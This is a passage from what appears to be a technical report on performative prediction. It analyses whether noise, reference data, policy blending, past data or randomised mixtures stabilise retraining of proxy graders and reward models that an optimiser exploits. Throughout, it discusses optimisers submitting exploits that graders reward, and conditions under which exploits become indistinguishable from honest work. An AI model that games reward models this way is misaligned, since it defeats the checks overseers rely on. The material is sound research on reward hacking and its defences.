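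If we blur the inputs with σ = 0.1 only in the calculation, the chi-squared divergence between any two blurred distributions is at most about 0.04, because the inputs differ by at most 0.02. With these blurred values and its other constants unchanged, the paper's formula gives a contraction factor of about 0.53 and so predicts convergence. The real process still alternates, because we haven't added any noise to it.

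Adding noise to the training data does change the process. Suppose the developers add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to every input before refitting, and extend the lines to inputs outside the original range. Minimising the squared error now gives

u′ = 3.75u/(u² + 1).

Starting from 1.5, u moves to 1.73, 1.62 and then 1.67, converging to √2.75 ≈ 1.66. The noise stops the oscillation, but the new stable point is not the best fit to the data that the deployed proxy receives. On the real inputs, the proxy predicts 2.75, while the ideal prediction is 3.75. (These calculations, like the others in this part, are original.)

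The noise required for a general guarantee follows from the sharper chi-squared theorem, whose contraction factor is √ε M/γ. Suppose that each output moves by at most ah when the predictions change by h on average (in the root-mean-square sense), and that the developers train on data blurred with standard deviation σ. Chi-squared is then at most exp(a²h²/σ²) − 1. For small h this is about a²h²/σ², so ε is a²/σ² and the condition for contraction is

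σ > aM/γ.

The theorem needs a bound for every pair of proxies, however. If h can be as large as H, the condition becomes

σ > aH/√ln(1 + γ²H²/M²).

For squared error with predictions and true values between 0 and 1, M, γ and H are all 1 and σ must exceed about 1.2a, so the noise must be wider than the largest move any change of proxy can cause.

This much noise also makes exploits harder for the grader to tell apart from honest reports. Suppose all honest reports, with a true value of 1, are at one point, and an equal number of exploits, with a true value of 0, are at another point one unit away. A grader fitted to unblurred data gives the exploits a score of 0. Training with σ = 0.2 leaves that score practically zero, but it rises to 0.12 with σ = 0.5 and to 0.41 with σ = 1.2, the noise level the guarantee requires if a = 1. Retraining converges to a proxy that is stable for the blurred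 distribution, and that proxy can keep rewarding an exploit that the unblurred data would have revealed.

Adding noise also doesn't solve the problem of rare outputs. If two graders disagree only about a very rare exploit, h is tiny. An optimiser may still respond by moving some reports a whole unit, in which case a must be enormous, and σ must grow with a.

With a finite log, developers also have to average over the noise. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that smoothing a distribution is not the same as adding noise to its samples. Adding noise once to each of 100,000 reports produces 100,000 slightly different reports, which still form a discrete set. Drawing fresh noise each time the grader sees a report comes closer to smoothing the distribution.

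### Text has no natural blur

Adding Gaussian noise makes sense only if outputs are points in a space where small changes in position make small differences, which isn't true of essays and programs.

Zhang and colleagues also give conditions for discrete outcomes, where the noise can be a table of probabilities for changing each outcome into each other outcome. If every entry is positive, the blurred distributions have the same support. If the table is also an invertible matrix, the divergence between them is zero only when the original distributions are identical. For texts of a fixed length, both conditions hold if the noise replaces each token, with some probability, with one drawn at random from the vocabulary.

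Adding noise causes far larger problems for text than for numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the noise replaces 10% of the tokens in a text. Chi-squared between the noised versions of two fixed texts is about 810,000 if the texts differ in one token, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ if they differ in three. The noise also destroys what the grader is supposed to judge. It would replace about a hundred tokens in a 1,000-token program, which would then almost certainly not run, and the developers would have to decide whether a broken copy of a correct program still counts as correct.

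Developers could instead add Gaussian noise to an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. The calculations above then apply to distances between embeddings. But if a forged report and an honest one have nearly the same embedding, even a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

### Responses that contain their own noise

Sometimes the behaviour is already noisy, so no noise needs to be added. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare two models of how people respond to a classifier. The first is the standard model, in which perfectly informed people cluster exactly at the threshold and leave an empty strip below it. Letting costs vary between people changes who moves but not where they move to. People who only approximately maximise their gains may overshoot the threshold but never stop short of it, so the strip remains.

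The strip makes retraining fragile. Suppose a few loan applicants never change their features. The strip then contains only these applicants. Lowering the cutoff into the strip corrects mistakes about them and admits nobody who was gaming the old cutoff. Strategic applicants then gather at the lower cutoff, and the next refit raises it again. For a single feature that predicts repayment, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable cutoff exists when some but not all of the population is non-strategic, and that retraining alternates between two cutoffs.

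Their alternative is the noisy response model, in which each person perceives the classifier θ as θ + η, where η is an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to this perceived classifier. The errors represent anything that makes people miss their target, including poor information and imperfect control over their features. Adding noise directly to people's final features would also smooth the distribution, but some people would then spend more on the change than acceptance is worth to them.

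Under noisy response, the distribution map satisfies

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ).

The proof treats each response as a function of the person's original features and the rule as that person perceives it. Only the perceived rule depends on θ, and it follows a Gaussian centred on θ. By the data-processing inequality, changing θ can't shift the distribution of responses more than it shifts the distribution of perceived rules. The total variation between two such Gaussians is at most the distance between their centres divided by 2σ. The data-processing inequality also made a small blurred value uninformative, but it is useful here because the noise is part of the behaviour.

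The same argument works for chi-squared, although this result is not in the paper. Under noisy response, χ² is at most exp(‖θ − θ′‖²/σ²) − 1, so it is finite for every pair of classifiers. Any behaviour that a new rule leads to has already occurred under the old one, among people who happened to misjudge the old rule badly enough.

Suppose applicants misjudge a lender's cutoff with a standard deviation of 10 points, and retraining moves the cutoff by 5. Total variation is then at most 0.25 and chi-squared at most 0.28. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the bound on total variation is 2.5, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1, and the bound on chi-squared is 72 billion.

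Jagadeesan and colleagues remark that their bound implies that retraining converges for smooth, strongly convex losses, but this is true only if σ is large enough. In the total-variation version of the convergence proof, the contraction factor is Rε/γ, where R is the largest difference between the gradients of two outputs. With ε = 1/(2σ), retraining contracts if σ > R/(2γ). They prove that a locally stable classifier exists for the classification error they study, which is weaker than convergence. In their simulation of 100,000 people, noise with a variance of 0.1 greatly reduced the oscillations that appeared under the standard model.

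### What real responses look like

The main evidence against the standard model is that the pile and the strip don't appear in real data. American credit scores from 2003 have no visible break at the common cutoff of 620. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get and gives owners a reason to post fake reviews. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite an earlier study that nonetheless found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.

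Neither case shows that responses are noisy. The data would also be smooth if few people gamed the scores, and the authors acknowledge that lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information.

A field experiment in Kenya gives more direct evidence. Participants used an app that imitated digital lending and earned a reward if it classified them as having a high income. When the researchers showed them the coefficients of the decision rule, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Without the coefficients, the responses were even noisier, and many participants did not change their behaviour in the right direction.

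New York's school exams are the exception. Before the 2012 reforms, the number of scores jumped at the pass mark because teachers nudged some scores over it. These teachers knew the exact rule and had exact control over the marks, as the standard model assumes. The jump disappeared once they lost most of this control, although students still had strong reasons to want to pass.

### Are capable optimisers less noisy?

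As σ shrinks, noisy response approaches the standard model, and the constant 1/(2σ) grows without limit. If more capable optimisers find a proxy's threshold more accurately, this repair weakens as they improve.

This is an inference, because Jagadeesan and colleagues do not compare agents of different ability, but the cases they describe support it indirectly. In Kenya, better information made responses less noisy, and in New York, people with full information and full control produced a sharp jump. An AI system that can query a grader thousands of times and edit every word of its output has more information and control than a loan applicant. The inference is weaker where the proxy is secret and queries are limited, since even a very capable optimiser may then misjudge the threshold.

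Even a noisy optimiser may not produce the smooth distribution that the bound requires. The bound relies on many people making independent errors, which average out over the population. A language model trained against a reward model makes one set of errors, and all its outputs share them. Training runs with the same settings can differ greatly, as they did in the experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. The average over many runs might therefore change smoothly with the proxy while the single model that developers deploy jumps from one behaviour to another. A KL penalty spreads out a single model's responses, but this effect also fades as optimisation gets stronger.

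### Can the proxy supply the noise?

If the optimiser is precise, developers could make the proxy random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies classifiers that accept each person with a published probability. If this probability rises slowly enough with the feature, changing the feature improves a person's chances too little to justify the effort. For a broad class of cost functions, Braverman and Garg prove that the most efficient classifier (counting both accuracy and the effort that qualified people waste) gives everyone a reason to reveal their true features.

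The lender can add noise by drawing a new cutoff for each applicant from a Gaussian centred on 620. Suppose each point costs the same to gain, and acceptance is worth the cost of 20 points. By this report's own calculation, no applicant gains by raising their score if the standard deviation is at least 8 points. Behaviour then no longer depends on the proxy, and every sensitivity bound holds with ε = 0.

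The repair fails with less noise than this. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), people must act before the random draw, so they respond to their average chance of acceptance. All applicants therefore face the same smooth acceptance curve. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, everyone who moves goes to the same score, about 4.8 points above the average cutoff. If retraining lowers the average cutoff by 5 points, that shared score also falls by 5 points, and chi-squared is infinite again. To reproduce noisy response, the lender would have to tell each applicant a different cutoff in advance and then apply it.

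Geary and Gouk prove that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, because a randomised classifier can pick the deterministic one every time. They also claim that it is strictly more accurate when two equally good classifiers, both with some error, must be gamed in different ways. Their proof assumes that people who respond optimally to a classifier always maximise its error. But when qualified people have to move to be accepted, their response reduces the error, so this second claim needs a further condition.

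Retraining itself can remove the randomness. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, people have a score from 1 to 100, those with at least 50 are qualified, and raising a score by one point uses up a third of the value of acceptance. Suppose the classifier accepts scores of 49 with probability 1/3, scores of 50 with probability 2/3, and everything above that with certainty. Nobody gains by changing their score, so the scores in the data are the true ones. The best fit to these data is a sharp cutoff at 50, but once the developers deploy it, people with 48 and 49 move up to 50. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a randomised classifier is more accurate than every deterministic one, some other classifier is even more accurate on the behaviour that the randomised one induces. Developers who want the benefit of randomness must therefore commit to keeping it even when another classifier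 fits the data better. The law may also forbid different outcomes for applicants with identical features.

Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisy instead, for example by restricting the information the classifier receives. Refitting cannot undo this noise, because the classifier never receives the clean features. They construct a case in which a deterministic classifier with noisy features is more accurate than any deterministic classifier with clean ones, although without gaming the noise could only reduce accuracy. If a grader receives only blurred inputs, both in training and in use, a chi-squared bound on the blurred distribution applies directly. The grader still can't distinguish an exploit from honest work when the difference between them is within the noise, and for text the developers would first have to find a blur that preserves what they want to grade.

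## Does mixing in a reference distribution or past data repair the bound?

Noise gives two distributions a common support by spreading each one out, whereas mixing adds the same component to both. Developers can mix fixed reference data into the training set, blend a new policy with the old one before deployment, or retrain on earlier rounds as well as the latest. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited.

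### Adding a fixed reference distribution

Let U be a fixed distribution of labelled outputs that gives every possible output some probability. Instead of fitting the next proxy to D(θ), the developers fit it to

(1 − λ)D(θ) + λU,

where λ is the share of reference data. Every training distribution now has the support of U, so the density ratio exists for any pair of proxies. Suppose that an exploit has probability u under U, that the old proxy never provokes it, and that the new proxy provokes it with probability m. Its probability in the training data rises from λu to λu + (1 − λ)m, which contributes

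(1 − λ)²m²/(λu)

to chi-squared. With λ = 0.01, u = 10⁻⁶ and m = 0.01, this is about 9,800. The KL divergence is only about 0.13 nats.

The sharper chi-squared theorem needs √ε M/γ to be below 1. If m grows as k times the change in the proxy, √ε is at least (1 − λ)k/√(λu), so contraction requires

k < (γ/M) √(λu)/(1 − λ).

In the example, k must be below roughly 10⁻⁴·γ/M. With M = γ, a typical change of 0.1 in the predictions could introduce at most about one exploit per 100,000 reports.

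| Reference data | λ | u | Chi-squared at m = 0.01 | Largest k, for M = γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit is one in a million | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 9,800 | 0.0001 |
| Same, but half of all training data | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 0.0014 |
| Exploit is one in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Uniform over 100-token texts, exploit is one exact text | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁹⁸ | 10⁻²⁵¹ |
| Same, exploit is any text with a certain ten-token phrase | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁻²⁵ |

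The last two rows assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A uniform distribution technically covers every text, but the resulting constants are useless. Only the third row gives a usable constant, and whoever builds that reference set must already know the exploit.

The chi-squared theorems also give no weight to disagreements about outputs that never appear in the data, and mixing partly corrects this. Suppose two graders differ by 1 on the exploit and agree on everything else, and the optimiser submits the exploit in 1% of reports under the more lenient grader and never under the other. With mixing, the distance between the graders is √(λu) instead of zero. But with M = γ = 1, contraction requires λu > 0.01(1 − λ), so the training data must already contain about as many exploits as the optimiser would submit under the lenient grader.

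Retraining itself may need far less, because in Hardt's squared-loss analysis an output's frequency doesn't matter as long as it is positive, and adding U makes it positive for every output. If the reference labels mark the exploit as worthless, the first refitted model learns this, however small u is. In practice, the training set may be too small to include the exploit. With λu = 10⁻⁸, a set of 100,000 reports has only a 0.1% chance of containing it.

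### A weaker loop, and what it settles on

Mixing is more useful for distances that were already finite. The reference data cancel when we subtract one training distribution from another, so mixing multiplies both total variation and Wasserstein-1 by exactly 1 − λ. If the reference data satisfy the same smoothness condition, the contraction factor of Perdomo and colleagues becomes (1 − λ)εβ/γ. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining has no guarantee when ε is too large for the original condition. For example, a loop with εβ/γ = 2 fails that condition, but with mixing it contracts once λ exceeds 0.5.

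Retraining on a mixture with reference data produces a proxy that is stable for the mixture but not for the real distribution. Suppose a proxy predicts an average outcome, and deploying the prediction θ makes that average 1 + 2θ. Starting from zero, retraining without reference data gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15. If 60% of the training data are reference data with an average of 1, the update becomes 1 + 0.8θ, and the predictions go 1, 1.8, 2.44 and converge to 5. But when the developers deploy 5, the real average is 11. The stable point of the real loop is −1, far from 5.

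A small share λ of reference data shifts the refit less. By the total-variation argument, fitting to the mixture instead of the real data moves a refit by at most λR/γ, where R is the largest difference between the gradients of two outputs. This bound is 0.01 when λ = 0.01 and R = γ. But a share that small reduces the feedback by only 1%.

Hardt's penalty on large predictions is a special case of mixing. Under squared loss, a penalty of strength δ has the same effect as adding examples whose true value is always zero, so that they make up δ/(1 + δ) of the training set. Hardt also shows how to undo the distortion when the response is linear, using only two refits and without waiting for convergence. In the example above, the prediction first changes by 1 and then by 0.8. Dividing the ratio of these changes, 0.8, by the real data's share, 0.4, gives the true feedback strength, 2. The first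 update then gives the constant term, 1, so the developers can calculate the stable point, −1, and deploy it directly. This calculation would give the wrong answer for an exploit that appears suddenly at some score, because the response would not be linear.

Penalising the distance between successive models gives no comparable guarantee. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* analyses retraining with this penalty. For a penalty of strength p, the factor is (εβ + p)/(γ + p). If εβ/γ is 2, the factor approaches 1 as p grows but stays above it.

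### Real data in language-model training

The best-developed theory of mixing concerns generative models that train partly on their own output. In Hardt's version, a share s of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source of real text. If each model fits its training data exactly, the gap between its next-token probabilities and those of the real text is multiplied by s each round. Even with 90% model-generated data, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. The gap still shrinks to zero if the share of real data declines over time, provided the shares from all rounds add up to infinity.

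Keeping all earlier data slows this down. Hardt shows that if every round adds the same amount of data to a growing pool, and a fraction r of each addition is real, the gap shrinks like t⁻ʳ after t rounds. For r = 0.1, reducing the gap to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) allows for models that cannot fit the data exactly. If real data have weight 1 and generated data have weight w, retraining is stable near the model fitted only to real data when w(1 + Lε/α) < ½. Here ε measures how far that model is from the data, and L and α describe the shape of the likelihood. Even with a perfect fit, the condition requires more than two thirds of the data to be real, though the same real data can be reused each time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may also be stable with a smaller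 share of real data.

Both results describe a model that imitates its training data, with nobody optimising against it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) comes closer to optimisation, because people select the outputs that go into the next training set. Without real data, the loop converges but the outputs lose their variety. The paper proves that adding real data can make the process stable while still increasing the reward. However, selecting from existing outputs only changes their frequencies. Similarly, each new model in Hardt's analysis is a weighted average of the initial model and the real text, so it can only produce outputs that were already possible under one of them. An optimiser searching for exploits is not limited to outputs that were already possible.

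### Mixing does not smooth a jump

In an earlier example, raising an exploit's score from 0.799 to 0.801 took m from 0 to 1. With reference data in the training set, the exploit's share jumps by 1 − λ instead of 1. The jump is the same size however small the change in score, so no finite ε works under chi-squared, total variation or Wasserstein-1.

In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 for predictions of at least ½ and 1 for lower ones, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. If the developers mix in reference data with equal numbers of zeros and ones, with weight λ, the predictions alternate between 0.005 and 0.995 for λ = 0.01, and between 0.45 and 0.55 for λ = 0.9. A larger λ makes the swings smaller, but they continue indefinitely for any λ below 1.

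With lopsided reference data, retraining can settle on a wrong prediction. If all the reference outcomes are 0 and they make up a share λ = 0.6 of the mixture, retraining settles at 0.4. The real outcome under that prediction is always 1, so the proxy is stable on the mixture but wrong about every real outcome.

### Blending the new policy with the old one

Developers who control the optimiser can limit the change in behaviour directly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which replaces a policy π with

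π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

where π′ is a policy that usually picks the actions with the highest estimated value. In each state, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities is at most α, whether or not π and π′ have any action in common.

The KL divergence of new against old is still infinite if π′ takes an action that π never takes. The KL divergence of old against new is at most −ln(1 − α), and chi-squared with the new policy in the denominator is at most α/(1 − α). The chi-squared proof needs only one order to be finite, but the bound must shrink with the square of the change in the proxy, so α must too.

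Total variation allows larger steps. Suppose each output is a single action, and the developers set α to c times the latest change in the proxy. The total-variation argument then bounds each change in the proxy by Rc/γ times the previous one, so retraining converges if Rc/γ is below 1. New exploits and jumps in π′ cannot prevent this, because α caps their effect.

The proxy can converge because the optimiser has almost stopped changing. If Rc/γ = 0.5 and the first α is 0.1, all later values of α add up to at most another 0.1, so at least 80% of the final behaviour comes from the original policy. The proxy is stable for this blend, but a fresh optimiser might exploit it easily.

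The limit weakens on longer tasks because the mixture chooses between π and π′ at every step. In Kakade and Langford's proof, the chance of having taken at least one action from π′ within t steps is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. For α = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 63%, so an exploit that needs only one new action could appear in most attempts. Choosing once per attempt instead would keep the total variation distance between the mixture's and π's distributions over whole attempts at or below α.

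Kakade and Langford studied how to improve a policy, not how to retrain a reward model. Let A be the average advantage of π′, which measures how much better its actions are than those of π in the states that π visits. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, setting α = (1 − γ)A/4 guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8. For A = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small steps help because similar policies visit similar states, so value estimates made under the old policy remain informative about the new one. If the reward comes from a proxy, though, a successful exploit counts as an improvement.

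Their algorithm also needs a form of coverage. Its training episodes start from a chosen "restart distribution" μ, so that it learns about states the current policy rarely reaches. They illustrate the need for this with a two-state problem in which ordinary gradient training reduced visits to an important state from 20% to as little as one in ten million. When no available policy has an average advantage above e, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

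e/(1 − γ)² × the largest ratio of the best policy's state frequency to μ.

Suppose the best policy spends 1% of its time in a state to which μ gives probability 10⁻⁶. The ratio is 10,000, and with e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 the limit on the shortfall is also 10,000, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. Like U, the restart distribution can give every state positive probability and still leave the constant too large to be useful.

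*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration still lacks a version for approximate value functions that keeps the guarantee of improvement at every step. This gap is a further problem for large neural networks.

### Retraining on past rounds

Developers who don't control the optimiser can still keep their old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies proxies fitted to a weighted combination of the distributions from earlier rounds, which it calls snapshots. Its main positive result concerns the average of the last two:

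Dₜ = ½D(fₜ) + ½D(fₜ₋₁).

Two successive training sets share the snapshot D(fₜ₋₁), so only half of the data changes. The paper concludes that each change in the proxy is at most (√3/2)(√ε M/γ) times the larger of the previous two changes. This would raise the convergence threshold for √ε M/γ from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The result uses a stricter sensitivity assumption, which matches the one for plain retraining only when the norm ratio C is close to 1. By the paper's formula, training on two snapshots is best, and training on more than five is worse than plain retraining.

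The proof contains an arithmetic slip. If successive proxies differ by at most one unit, proxies two rounds apart can differ by two units, so the squared distance can be 4, but the proof uses 2. With the correct value, the factor √3/2 becomes 1 and the threshold stays at 1.

A counterexample confirms that the stated inequality is false. Let the proxy predict a number θ between −0.01 and 0.01, and let the outcome be +1 with probability ½(1 + 1.1θ) and −1 otherwise. Here √ε M/γ is about 1.11 and C is 1, so successive changes should shrink. But averaging two snapshots gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.55(θₜ + θₜ₋₁), and the predictions' distance from the stable point at zero eventually grows by about 7% per round, until they reach the edge of the allowed range.

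Averaging helps when retraining overshoots. If each refit responds to a deviation x with −rx, plain retraining converges only for r below 1. Retraining on the average of the last two snapshots gives xₜ₊₁ = −r(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2, which converges for r below 2. Past data therefore damp oscillations but cannot stop feedback that keeps pushing in one direction.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this. The first used the credit data and the Resample-if-Rejected response of *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, with δ = 0.55, and averaged 500 runs of up to 50 rounds. It measured how much a newly deployed model's loss changed after the population reacted to it. Using two snapshots instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in the early rounds, and lengthening the window further gave progressively smaller reductions. Longer windows also reduced oscillations in the loss,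 although the loss was sometimes higher along the way. All the methods ended with nearly the same loss. For convex classes, the theory already guarantees that plain retraining converges at δ = 0.55, so the experiment tests the speed of convergence, not the higher threshold.

The second experiment simulated Uber and Lyft setting prices at 11 locations in Boston. Longer windows again mostly reduced the change in loss, but they did worse at first because the data still reflected the random starting prices.

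Rank and colleagues use past data differently, to reduce the number of samples each deployment needs. Their algorithm for slowly changing environments combines samples from several deployments of the same policy and gives the recent ones more weight. This multiplies the number of samples needed per deployment by (v − 1)vᵏ⁻¹/(vᵏ − 1), where k is the number of deployments and v sets the weighting. For k = 5 and v = 1.2, each deployment needs about 28% as many samples. The algorithm also converged faster than the alternatives in their simulations. However, it works with a fixed list of states and actions.

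Past data can prevent a grader from forgetting an exploit. Suppose an optimiser alternates between exploits A and B. A grader refitted only to the latest reports learns to reject A in one round, from data with no examples of B, and learns to reject B in the next, from data with no examples of A. Data from two consecutive rounds contain both exploits, so a flexible enough grader fitted to them can reject both. If there are only finitely many exploits and all past data are kept, each exploit has to be discovered only once, provided the labellers recognise it and the sample is large enough.

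No average of snapshots covers an exploit that is absent from all of them. When the exploit first appears, the chi-squared divergence of the new training distribution against the old one is infinite for any positive weight on the new snapshot. A long window also dilutes new evidence. With ten equally weighted snapshots, an exploit that has just reached 10% of reports makes up only 1% of the training data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves a related limit under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues. In its construction, each deployment reveals one new dimension of the problem, and the old snapshots contain no information about later dimensions, however they are weighted. In the worst case, past data can therefore reduce the contraction factor εβ/γ by at most half.

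## Can randomising over models avoid the bound?

Mixing models and training on past data do not remove a sudden jump in behaviour, and such a jump may leave retraining with no single stable model to find. In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 for predictions of at least ½ and 1 for lower ones, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

Suppose instead that the developers deploy 0.5 half the time and 0.49 the other half. The first prediction leads to an outcome of 0 and the second to an outcome of 1, so the combined data contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. The best single prediction for these data is 0.5, which has an average squared loss of 0.25. Randomising between 0.5 and 0.49 gives an average squared loss of 0.255, so refitting could improve on it by only 0.005.

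A mixture, in this sense, is a probability distribution over models from which the developers draw the one they deploy. Its stability gap is its average loss minus the lowest average loss that any fixed model would have had on the same data. Moving 0.49 closer to ½ shrinks the gap towards zero, although no mixture reaches exactly zero in this example. Farina and Perdomo prove that a large family of ordinary learning algorithms finds mixtures with a small gap, whatever the distribution map. (The worked examples below are original unless a source is named.)

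### From low regret to a stable mixture

An online learning algorithm chooses a model θₜ in each round and then receives a loss function ℓₜ for that round. Its regret after T rounds is

Regret_T = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ),

which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that this quantity grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks each loss function after seeing θₜ. For convex losses, online gradient descent is one such algorithm. It takes a small step downhill on the latest loss in every round.

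To apply such an algorithm to a proxy, the developers deploy θₜ, draw a data point zₜ from D(θₜ), and use ℓ(zₜ; θ) as the loss function for round t. After T rounds they deploy a model drawn uniformly at random from θ₁, …, θ_T. Farina and Perdomo prove that the stability gap of this mixture, in expectation over the samples, is at most Regret_T/T. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm, but no condition on D.

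For the proof, fix any rival model θ*. The mixture's average disadvantage against it is

(1/T) Σ E_{z∼D(θₜ)}[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)].

The algorithm saw only the sample zₜ, not the whole distribution. Let Vₜ be the resulting error in round t:

Vₜ = E_{z∼D(θₜ)}[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)] − [ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*)].

Because the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier samples determine θₜ, and zₜ is then a fresh draw from D(θₜ). Vₜ therefore has mean zero given the earlier samples. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and its sum also has mean zero, even though each model depends on all the data before it. The remaining term is the average difference on the samples, which is at most Regret_T/T by the definition of regret.

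Known regret bounds now give rates. Let G be the largest gradient of the loss and W the greatest distance between two available models.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, if G = W = γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Online gradient descent | 3GW/(2√T) | 22,500 |
| γ-strongly convex | Online gradient descent, or retraining on all past data | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | About 340 |

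These bounds hold on average over many possible runs. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo add a term that grows with the square root of (ln N)/T, where N is the number of models needed to cover the whole model set to a given precision. Since ln N is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a proxy with a million parameters would need billions of rounds before this term became small.

### The threshold example with all past data

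Retraining on all past data, with every round weighted equally, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the threshold example, each new prediction is simply the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7. From the third round on, every odd round predicts exactly ½ and leads to an outcome of 0. Every even round t from the fourth on predicts ½ − 1/(2(t − 1)), just below the threshold, and leads to an outcome of 1. (The formula that Farina and Perdomo print for this sequence does not match their own rule for a prediction of exactly ½, so these values are recalculated.)

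The mixture's stability gap is 0.194 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. The general bound for 1,000 rounds is 0.008. Almost all the models in the mixture predict values close to ½, the prediction with the lowest loss when deployed alone, so in this case the mixture is nearly optimal as well as stable.

The random draw is essential. If the developers stop after an odd round and deploy only the latest model, which predicts ½, the outcome is always 0. That model's loss is then 0.25, while a prediction of 0 would have had no loss on the same data.

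### Why no density ratio appears

The convergence proofs for a single proxy compare an average over D(θ) with an average over D(θ′), so they need a limit on how different these distributions are. The regret proof doesn't make this comparison, because each of its terms evaluates both θₜ and the rival θ* on data from D(θₜ). If an exploit first appears in round t, it enters both losses with its actual frequency, whatever its probability under D(θₜ₋₁). The developers deploy θₜ and collect new data, so they don't have to predict the response to θₜ from old data.

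However, the proof never evaluates the rival on the behaviour that the rival itself would cause. The proof needs no sensitivity bound only because it omits this evaluation.

The theorem also requires people to respond to the particular model that the developers draw, as students respond to individual predictions in Farina and Perdomo's school example. If the outcome in the threshold example depended instead on the average of 0.5 and 0.49, it would always be 1, and a fixed prediction of 1 would easily beat the mixture. Applicants who have to act before a lender draws its cutoff likewise can't respond to the particular cutoff. For a language model, the theorem fits a procedure in which developers draw a reward model and then train a policy against it, which requires a new policy for every draw.

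### A single stable model can be out of reach

With a smooth distribution map, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when εβ/γ can exceed 1, finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes PPAD as a class of problems for which a combinatorial principle guarantees a solution. PPAD-complete problems are among the hardest in this class, and an efficient algorithm for any of them is thought unlikely.

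The hardness result holds even for squared error when the data shift as an affine function of the model (a linear function plus a constant). If the developers want a gap of 0.001, the proof applies once εβ/γ can be as large as about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that learns about the population only by refitting needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

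Neither result applies to mixtures, which need far fewer deployments than the table above suggests if the proxy has few parameters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) replaces gradient descent with a cutting-plane method. Each deployment yields a batch of responses, and the average gradient over the batch rules out part of the remaining set of models. When that set is small enough, the method calculates the mixture's weights from the recorded gradients, with no further deployments. For d parameters and a target gap g, it needs about d ln(1/g) deployments, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 690, whereas the gradient-descent bound is 2.25 million rounds when GW = 1. For a reward model with a billion parameters, d ln(1/g) is about 7 billion, which exceeds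 the gradient-descent bound.

The same paper shows that if the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, the developers can average the parameters of the models in the cutting-plane method's mixture and use the resulting single model instead, which is stable to the same accuracy. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can cycle. Averaging fails in the threshold example, where the average of 0.5 and 0.49 always leads to an outcome of 1 and has a gap of about 0.255.

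Both papers rely on convex losses for their algorithms, and the guarantee can fail without convexity. In a counterexample from the second paper, the outcome always equals the prediction, and the loss is 1 minus the squared error, so it is highest when the model is right. Every mixture then has a gap of at least ¼, because at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 always does that much better. This artificial loss doesn't show that mixtures of neural networks fail. But a network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not cover the usual way of training one. It applies if the developers keep a fixed set of networks and learn only the weights for averaging their predictions, since squared error is convex in those weights. The rivals are then limited to other weighted averages of the same networks.

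### A stable mixture in which every report is an exploit

Stability is defined by comparison with other models on the data that appeared, so it doesn't limit the loss. The following example shows how large the loss can be even when stability holds.

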